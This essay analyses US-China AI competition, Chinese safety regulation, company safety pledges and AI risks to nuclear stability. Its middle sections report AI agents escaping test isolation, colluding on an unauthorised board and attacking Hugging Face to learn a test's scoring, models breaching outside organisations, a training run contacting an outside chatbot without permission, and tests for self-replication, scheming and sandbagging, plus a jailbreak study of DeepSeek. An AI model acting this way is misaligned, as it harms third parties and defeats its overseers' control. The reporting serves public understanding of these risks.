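Chinese officials use the word *anquan* for both content control and the control of catastrophic risk, so the two are easy to confuse. Content control concerns the output the public sees, such as whether a chatbot criticises the Communist Party. Catastrophic risk comes from what a model can do, such as help someone make a pathogen or copy itself to other computers.

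China is much better at content control than at preventing misuse of its models. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, regulators and companies have concentrated on keeping models in line with party priorities, though their focus is now widening. The essay cites US government research that used standard tricks to get around the safeguards on DeepSeek's models. The models gave harmful answers 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. A company can evidently satisfy the censors and still release a model that will help almost any criminal who knows these tricks. However, the figures are for DeepSeek's 2025 models, and the US government has an interest in the result.

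Content control could still help with catastrophic risk. The CAC already has staff, registration procedures and the power to keep a chatbot off the market. It could add a test for help with biological weapons to the existing assessment faster than Washington could create a licensing system. But this would not solve the problem of open-weight models, because a filter on a company's own servers has no effect on a copy downloaded abroad.

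China's broad definition of safety also affects diplomacy. OhmyNews lists ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity among the concerns in Framework 3.0, alongside the catastrophic risks that American politicians discuss. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of the state's approach are fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies. An American negotiator could agree to cooperate on "AI safety" and then find that the Chinese side wants to discuss censorship or chip exports. Negotiators would avoid much of this confusion by naming specific dangers, such as agents that escape a test environment.

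### Frontier safety work in China

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has run the most detailed public tests of catastrophic risk in China. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of 18 models in seven areas. Eight of the models were Chinese, nine American and one French, and they ranged from small open models to Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini.

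The researchers considered where a model would be used, who might cause harm with it and what it could do. They drew a yellow line for early warnings and a red line for intolerable outcomes. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and developers can deploy it with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk is under control.

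| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Researchers could not rule out yellow for most models |
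| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The researchers tested whether an agent could replicate itself by copying its weights and software to other machines without human supervision, and their tests for scheming included whether a model deliberately did badly to hide its abilities. The Foreign Affairs essay overstates the results when it says that the laboratory "identified biological and chemical risks in most models", because the researchers called for closer study before anyone made such a claim. They also found that newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

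These results are old, and Kimi K3's simulated attacks a year later have superseded the finding about cyberattacks. The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (version 1.5), covers five of the areas, uses harder cyberattack scenarios, and tests some countermeasures. It also examines how agents can change for the worse as they add to their own memory and tools.

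Concordia AI's results are less reassuring. It monitors frontier models year-round and published a new edition of its survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, in July 2026. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that by August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

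Not all Chinese institutions consider loss of control urgent. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control of AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Its ranking seems hard to reconcile with the preface to Framework 3.0, though officials can call for vigilance about a risk they think is years away.

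Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and the company now called Z.ai, signed commitments on safety teams and testing before release. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by China Media Project, saw "a surprising consensus" in such promises between developers in the two countries. China Media Project itself stresses that party goals limit what individual companies and scientists can do.

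Z.ai has since gone further than most. In November 2026, it and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). The *Framework* argues that a developer should act on signs of danger earlier if it plans to publish the weights, because it can't control the model afterwards. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 in stages, which at least gives a developer a chance to notice problems before everyone has a copy.

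Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This may be right for the average model, but they also point out that users of an open model may never install a correction. If Z.ai discovered after release that a model's agents ignored orders to stop, it could not make users switch to a corrected version.

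China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who has called for attention to "existential risks" from AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes it as a possible channel for working with foreign partners on catastrophic risks. However, the network can only advise and has no power to order a company to delay a model.

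### Superintelligence or wide use?

In his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubts that Beijing is making a determined effort to build superintelligence first. The title refers to many Americans' assumption that China is racing them to it. He also shares the worry that talk of a race could start one.

Kulacki (2025) agrees in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists. He describes hundreds of Chinese companies competing to sell AI with immediate uses, especially factory robots. He relies heavily on one unnamed expert from a Chinese university, who told a meeting in Tokyo that there was some interest in AGI but that it was not driving party policy. An expert who wanted to reassure foreigners might say that even if it were untrue, but the account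 fits the adoption targets in AI Plus.

In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that the United States concentrates money and chips in a few companies that try to build the best model, while China treats AI as infrastructure, like a power grid, and tries to get it into as many industries as possible. Lu does not consider China's approach less risky in every respect, since its coordination costs are rising and nobody can predict when it will produce a breakthrough. He also says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. But in April 2023 the Politburo, the party's leading body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

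The companies are less ambiguous about pursuing AGI. Z.ai describes it as its mission, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company aimed for artificial superintelligence. Kulacki himself acknowledges that the big Chinese companies are pursuing AGI. Announcing such aims helps attract engineers and investors, which is a reason to discount the statements somewhat, but American companies have the same incentive and few people doubt their sincerity.

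Supporters of the race view also cite China's armed forces, which Xi has told to speed up "intelligentization" and which are to complete their basic modernisation by 2035. Qi Haotian, who writes in the same collection as Lu, thinks the military contest is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because each side wants to use AI to change the balance in its favour. *Red Lines* (June 2026), from the Center for a New American Security, called advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to American security and counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. All this is stronger evidence of military rivalry than of a race to superintelligence, because a navy can want better drones and faster intelligence analysis without wanting a machine that surpasses people at everything.

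Chip policy is probably better evidence. Beijing has taken a hard line on imports of Nvidia chips even though its companies are short of advanced ones. If it expected superintelligence within two years, it would want every good chip it could buy, but if it expected a long contest, it might turn them away to give Chinese chipmakers more customers. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, interprets the chip policy, tighter regulation and a willingness to slow model releases in roughly this way. She expects the contest to last a decade and to be won by whoever supplies AI to developing countries, sets the rules and makes the best use of AI in industry.

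The evidence suggests that Beijing, unlike several Chinese companies, is not racing to build superintelligence. This weakens the argument that the United States must hurry because China is about to build it. But the companies keep training better models with the government's encouragement, and leaders in Beijing could change their minds within weeks if an American laboratory produced a few alarming results. American planners will therefore consider what Chinese laboratories could do as well as what the party now wants, and Chinese planners have every reason to assess American laboratories the same way.

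### Beijing's own position

Beijing often says that humans must stay in control of AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects this and other Chinese statements dating back to 2023. MIRI wants an international halt to developing superintelligence, so it has a reason to present China as a willing partner, but the quotations are real and come from the top of the government.

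China wants the United Nations to lead on global AI rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussion of an international institution within the UN framework. In July 2025, days after Trump published his AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, and the Shanghai conference released an action plan with detailed safety proposals. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found it unclear how the plan would be carried out and described the details of the organisation as vague. Negotiating at the UN appeals to China because many developing countries there want access to AI and dislike rules written by a few rich states. The UN is also slow, so supporting a process there puts little constraint on Beijing in the meantime.

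Beijing was much less welcoming in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The next day Guo took a softer tone and asked for prompt safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

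China had a fair reason to be suspicious. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* points out that Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on exports to China. If both countries slow down by the same amount but only China has trouble buying chips, China may stay behind. An essay from CISS, the Tsinghua centre where Xiao works, suggests that warnings about AI have failed to unite countries because defining the risk has become a contest. Still, Beijing could have offered a slowdown on different terms, such as limits on training in return for an end to some chip controls, but it made no such offer in public.

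Some Chinese scientists want a slower pace. In February 2026 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a People's Daily commentator why safety should come first. China Daily published the interview as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". The party allows this view in its own newspapers, but it isn't policy.

### Words and binding acts

Rules that make companies withdraw products are better evidence of what a government wants than speeches praising human control, which need not slow any project. By this standard, Beijing is serious about political content and about protecting children from AI companions. On loss of control, it has so far produced mostly speeches, voluntary frameworks, and a policy on agents whose effect will depend on how regulators apply it. The United States has no federal law on loss of control either.

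Beijing can also change course quickly. The Foreign Affairs essay cites He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The government first praised the work, then punished him after scientists around the world protested. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and required central approval for research on human gene editing. A serious accident with a Chinese AI agent might have a similar effect, but if the agent can copy itself, a law passed afterwards could come too late.

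The mandatory standard for AI agents will be a better test of Beijing's priorities than another speech. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the final text requires companies to prove, before releasing an agent, that they can stop it, China will have a binding rule on loss of control that Washington lacks. But regulators may weaken the standard under pressure from industry, as they did with parts of the rules on human-like services.

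## Does racing make AI systems more dangerous?

Without binding national laws on loss of control, the safety of frontier AI depends largely on companies that compete with one another. Critics of the race argue that rivalry between states weakens regulation, which leaves safety to these companies, and that competition makes them test less, so dangerous failures become more likely. There is good evidence that competition has weakened companies' safety promises, but much less evidence that it caused the failures of 2026. Several times that year, American companies also slowed down while their rivals were close behind.

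### From rivalry to weaker rules

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. People who hold this belief accept more risk now because they expect to win first and impose rules later. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that they assume moving faster now produces a lasting lead, regulation greatly slows innovation, and the lead helps national security more than the missing safeguards harm it. He rejects all three assumptions. If he is right, a country that deregulates gains no lasting advantage and still faces the risks from its own and other countries' poorly supervised systems.

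Abiri's evidence that the belief shapes policy comes largely from statements by politicians and companies. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and that state AI laws might undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Chinese regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft of their 2023 rules on generative AI. Abiri acknowledges the Chinese evidence is more circumstantial, because Beijing deliberates in private.

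These statements show that people use the race as an argument against regulation, but not that the argument changes the result. Companies dislike costly rules anyway. Abiri cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook would surely have opposed a break-up even if China had no technology industry.

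Governments have also adopted some AI regulations despite the race. The US Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously, and California and New York then passed laws regulating frontier developers. Anthropic (2026) lists these two laws and the European Union's code of practice as examples of governments beginning to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. China has adopted binding rules on AI companions.

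But a company that must publish a plan still decides most of what goes in it. A regulator with the power to block an unsafe model could slow a company down far more, and no American regulator has that power over frontier models in general. Rivalry may therefore have more effect on how demanding the rules are than on whether they exist. It may also influence federal policymakers more than state legislators in California and New York, who are not responsible for relations with China.

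Abiri's case against the three assumptions is uneven. To show that leads don't last, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. But such percentages depend on how hard the tests are, and Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind since 2023, so American companies have kept renewing their lead. Still, seven months is not long, and a country that permanently gives up a safeguard to gain a few months is probably making a bad trade. On whether rules hurt competitiveness, he relies partly on research into environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects. That finding may hold for a duty to publish test results, but it is weak evidence about a rule that stops a company from training its next model for half a year.

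### What companies promise

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic risks in September 2023, and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), relied on conditional commitments. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't do so in time.

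Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

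This is unusually direct evidence, because Anthropic presents itself as careful and has said that competition made it weaken a promise. It also gave other reasons, writing that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold and that some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. It complained of an anti-regulatory political climate as well, which is roughly the link between weak rules and weak company promises that critics of the race describe.

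The change was also smaller than many people thought. Williams and Freund, who study AI governance at GovAI, point out that earlier versions already let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that it kept all its existing protections and promised regular public reports on risk. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading company would have alarmed governments and the public, but a report in which the company says the risk is too high and justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. On balance, they prefer an honest weak promise to a strong one that Anthropic would not keep.

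OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has a similar provision. Normally, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also do so during development. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" these requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause when it appeared.

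The conditions may not prevent large cuts to safeguards. Suppose safeguards were scored out of ten, with OpenAI at eight and a careless rival at two. OpenAI could drop to three and still be more protective than its rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, since criminals could already use the rival's model. Other companies with the same clause could then drop to three as well. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

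Both companies' provisions apply to any competitor, American or Chinese.

### Time for testing

The evidence that competition shortens testing is weaker. In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition is a likely cause, but OpenAI had also automated much of its testing, which can save time without making the tests worse.

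Fast progress can make testing less useful even if nobody shortens the tests. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to learn how much its models help people with biological work. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic says more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Regulators would have to slow the release of new models or find faster tests, because more studies of the same kind would also end too late.

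Safety measures also use chips that a company could otherwise use to serve customers. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for the new GPT-6 Astra model was so high in September that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI expanded its monitoring anyway, but a company less able to turn customers away might have decided differently.

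Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic was unsure that Claude was safe and did not want to start a race. ChatGPT's release started one anyway, and Amodei said the delay had real commercial consequences.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the most serious known AI failure of 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). The roughly 1,200 agents in the test were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents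 attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The attack happened because containment and monitoring failed, not because a company released a model too early. The agents were still inside a test, so a longer testing period would not have prevented the attack and might have given them more opportunities to attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the incident showed that developers should not rely only on sandboxes, which are closed computing environments for running untrusted software. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings and trains them without live internet access.

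Neither precaution needed a scientific breakthrough, so a company under less pressure might have adopted both before July. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it should have reacted sooner to containment failures. That fits the theory that racing makes companies careless, but it also fits overconfidence, which a company can have without any competitors.

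Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic and a competitor had thus made similar mistakes in the same few months. Both may have been in a hurry, or the whole industry may have misjudged what its agents could do.

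If haste was a cause, competition between American companies probably caused more of it than competition with China. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind, according to Amodei's estimate in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If OpenAI is slow to test and release a model, customers can switch to Anthropic or Google at once, and they have less reason to wait for a Chinese company to catch up.

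China may still matter indirectly. If a federal law slowed every American developer at once, the main competitive objection would be that Chinese companies would not slow down. Fear of China may therefore have helped preserve the domestic competition, even if nobody at OpenAI was thinking about a Chinese laboratory when they set up the test. It is less clear that a law would have prevented the attack, since California's law had been in force since January and did not prevent it.

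### Pauses in 2026

If competition left companies no choice, none of the following delays should have happened.

| When | Company | What it delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some of the training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Training in riskier environments | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
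| September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Early training of its next model | At least six weeks |

Axios reported that OpenAI paused in August, and Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in those tests. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model shows that it was not willing to release anything to stay ahead.

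The delays in August and September came after something had already gone wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for caution in August: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI began releasing Astra just 16 days later, but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group. The September pause came after a model in training consulted an outside chatbot without permission. Exame reported that monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and OpenAI needed about two and a half hours to stop the run. These delays are evidence that companies react to failures, but weaker evidence that they will slow down to prevent them.

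Anthropic's November delay is a better counterexample, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks and might have expected investors to object. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose instead. Caution may be less expensive than executives fear, though one day's share price is weak evidence.

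Competition can even spread good practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Companies can also follow each other in abandoning good practices, and Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's retreat from its pledge as an excuse for their own.

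Both companies now say they want common rules. On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold, and that shared standards would keep careful companies from losing ground. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI supported this by citing the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause. Leading companies could also benefit from limits that make it harder for others to overtake them. But if pausing alone did not put them at a disadvantage, they would have less need to ask for rules that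 bind everyone. Competition seems to make pauses shorter and rarer without preventing them.

### Using a lead to be careful

People who want the United States to stay ahead can reply with Ben Buchanan's plan to build a lead and then use it for safety. A country that is seven months ahead can spend three months on testing and still be first. Amodei wants the United States to slow down and coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In an essay on possible futures for 2028, Anthropic similarly argues that democracies must lead, and warns that Chinese laboratories are not far behind on model intelligence. On this view, anything that narrows the gap makes AI more dangerous because it leaves American developers less time for safety work.

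This is a serious argument, and Anthropic's six-week delay shows how it could work. Six weeks would use up only about a fifth of a seven-month lead, but if American companies delayed each new model by six weeks and never regained the time, five delays would use up nearly all of it. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, since they would have to wait for those models too. The value of a lead also depends on how hard the safety problems are. A seven-month lead is valuable if engineers need four months to build a reliable way to contain agents, but no lead that anyone has measured would be enough if they need ten years.

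A company acting alone also can't use its country's whole lead to slow down. If Anthropic alone stopped for six months, China might still be behind the United States, but OpenAI or Google would probably be ahead of Anthropic. To use the whole American lead, the top companies would have to slow down together, by agreement or because a law required it.

Using a lead for safety also requires a leader who is willing to slow down. Anthropic has promised in writing that if it is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The conditions are strict. "Highly capable" means that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model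 soon, which will be rare among companies that are a few months apart. The US government has made no such promise, and Trump has cited the American lead as a reason not to slow down.

The lead also disappears if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief then has a finished model without paying to train it. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic's policy now includes a somewhat lower standard, also meant to stop theft by states, only as a recommendation to the industry. Mathur reports that Anthropic has since built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

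Securing a model takes time. Anthropic is using part of its delay to protect its model weights, and it has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. A company that rushes to extend its lead may therefore make its models easier to steal. If China obtained an American model during a pause and used it at once, the pause would have delayed only the United States.

### Telling the two accounts apart

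Supporters and critics of the race can agree that competition puts pressure on safety, but they disagree about whether a larger lead relieves that pressure. If China's lag does grow to nine months, that will be a useful test of this. If a larger lead relieves the pressure, longer testing should follow as the gap widens, either because American companies choose it or because officials start asking for it. If testing times stay the same or fall, the United States is enlarging its lead without using it for safety. Outsiders could check this if companies published the dates when they finished training, finished testing and released each model.

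Anthropic's delay provides an earlier test. If OpenAI or Google releases a much better model in December and Anthropic still waits until January to start training, competition constrains it less than its own policy suggests. If Anthropic responds by starting sooner, its critics will have a strong case.

Accident investigations could also help if they established whether staff knew about a missing precaution and postponed it to meet a deadline, or whether nobody had thought of it. Racing explains the first kind of failure much better than the second. If developers under little commercial pressure had similar accidents just as often, the more likely cause would be that nobody yet knows how to contain capable agents.

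A binding federal law would help show whether American developers rush because of China or because of each other, since it would slow all of them together while Chinese companies carried on. If American developers then spent much longer on testing, they had mainly been rushing because of each other. If Congress refused to pass such a law for fear of China, or granted exemptions whenever a Chinese laboratory released a strong model, rivalry between the two states would matter more than the gap between their models suggests.

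## How could AI weaken nuclear and military stability?

When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company and OpenAI had days to work out what had happened. If an agent attacked a military network in the same way during a crisis, two governments might have only minutes to work it out. AI could also weaken stability when it works as intended, for example by helping one state find weapons that another relies on keeping hidden. Most of the evidence for these dangers comes from arguments and simulated games. Some uses of AI could also make war less likely.

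### The two arsenals

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. The American stockpile is about six times as large. The News reports SIPRI's figures for the United States and Russia as 3,700 to 4,400, and Kristensen and Korda put Russia near 4,400, so the American figure must be about 3,700.

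| January 2026 | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads available for use | about 3,700 | about 4,400 | about 620 |
| Deployed with missiles or aircraft | over 1,700 | over 1,700 | perhaps up to 34 |

Higher counts, such as the "more than 5,000" each for the United States and Russia in TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*, include retired warheads awaiting dismantling. China is adding warheads faster than any other country, but according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even the 1,000 it may have by 2030 would be about a quarter of the current American stockpile.

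China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first, a promise the United States has not made. China has also long kept its warheads apart from its missiles. These policies allow China to wait out an attack before responding, but only if enough of its weapons would survive.

China's practice is changing, however. According to Kristensen and Korda, the US Defense Department thinks China may now put warheads on a few mobile missiles during exercises and has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. China is also developing an early-warning system that could allow it to launch before incoming warheads land. It would break its no-first-use promise by mistake if it launched on a false warning, though launching on a correct one would arguably keep the promise.

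Arms-race stability was already poor before AI had much effect on it. The end of New START in February 2026 cut off a source of official data about American and Russian forces. SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more warheads, and Americans who support doing so cite China's build-up. Trump's planned Golden Dome missile defence, estimated to cost $1.2 trillion, may give China another reason to continue that build-up. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with either China or Russia on nuclear weapons since the treaty expired.

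### Finding hidden weapons

AI could make mobile missiles and submarines easier to find. Satellites and drones collect far more images than analysts can study, but AI can sort through them quickly. A program might detect a missile truck leaving its garage and predict its route. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, argues that such technology could tempt the stronger side to destroy the weaker side's nuclear force, while the weaker side might feel it had to "use it or lose it". Both effects would weaken crisis stability. If the weaker side builds more missiles in response, arms-race stability would weaken too.

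Finding most of the weapons is not enough for a successful first strike. If a state has 100 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, about ten would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be practically zero. Even at 99 percent, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one survived. These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others, but an attacker that broke into the network tracking all the launchers might find every one at once.

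Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radio waves and most light, so navies search mainly by sound, and AI cannot recognise a sound that no microphone picked up. A submarine moving at 10 knots could be anywhere within about 1,100 square kilometres an hour after a sensor loses it, and within about 39,000 square kilometres after six hours. An attacker would also have to find every armed submarine at about the same time.

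That protects the United States more than China. China has six ballistic missile submarines, and US officials privately told Kristensen and Korda that one on near-continuous patrol may carry nuclear warheads. An attacker that can keep several ships near a submarine is much less likely to have its attack spoiled by losing track of it.

Countermeasures will improve as well. A state can build decoys, make its submarines quieter and use AI to predict when satellites will pass overhead. Qi cites no test in which AI made a whole nuclear force vulnerable, so the evidence for this mechanism is weak. But a government may act on the fear that its weapons would not survive an attack, even if the enemy could not destroy them.

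### Faster warning and advice

AI can combine radar, satellite and other data and recommend a response within seconds. Leaders could use the time saved to think, or they could feel pressure to decide sooner because the other side is doing so. Deciding sooner would weaken crisis stability, since a leader with less time is less likely to discover that a warning was false.

The danger from AI in nuclear forces is still mostly potential. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems, but that its main role is assumed to be support work, such as predicting when equipment will need repair. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* reports that outsiders know little about how nuclear forces use AI, especially in China, which has published little about its nuclear command structure. According to the Irregular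 Warfare Center, the same study found that China is using large language models to evaluate threat patterns.

Better warning software should reduce the number of false alarms, but it also makes each remaining alarm easier to believe. Suppose that on any day of a crisis, the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. If the warning system never misses a real attack, an alarm has about a 9 percent chance of being real. If AI cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 10,000, this rises to 50 percent. With a tenth as many false alarms, the risk of a mistaken war would fall unless leaders became at least ten times as likely to act on each one.

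People may also trust an AI system more than it deserves. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) worry in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that officials could come to follow an AI adviser with so little thought that the AI would in effect make the decisions.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. The teams had to set rules for using a new AI weapon. Different teams received different descriptions of the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither difference had a significant effect on the experts' recommendations. This suggests that people may not adjust their trust to a system's reliability. However, only about 12 teams received each combination of accuracy and training, so the experiment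 could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Break-ins and accidents

AI's ability to attack computers is better documented than any other mechanism here, but the evidence comes from ordinary networks and simulations. Nuclear command systems are secret and probably much better isolated. Even so, a state that found an intruder in its command network would have reason to panic, because spying software can look the same as software designed to block a launch order later.

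The state might respond by allowing lower-ranking commanders to launch if they lost contact with the capital. Cutting communications would then no longer prevent retaliation, but an isolated officer could start a war by mistake. That risk would weaken crisis stability, and the search for backup weapons and networks would add to the arms race.

Autonomous forces create a similar problem because an observer cannot easily tell whether their actions were deliberate. Xiao writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that a malfunctioning system could look like a coordinated attack, and that AI's speed leaves less time to assess what happened. A drone does the same damage whether it fired because of a software fault or on orders, and its owner has an incentive to call any unsuccessful attack an accident.

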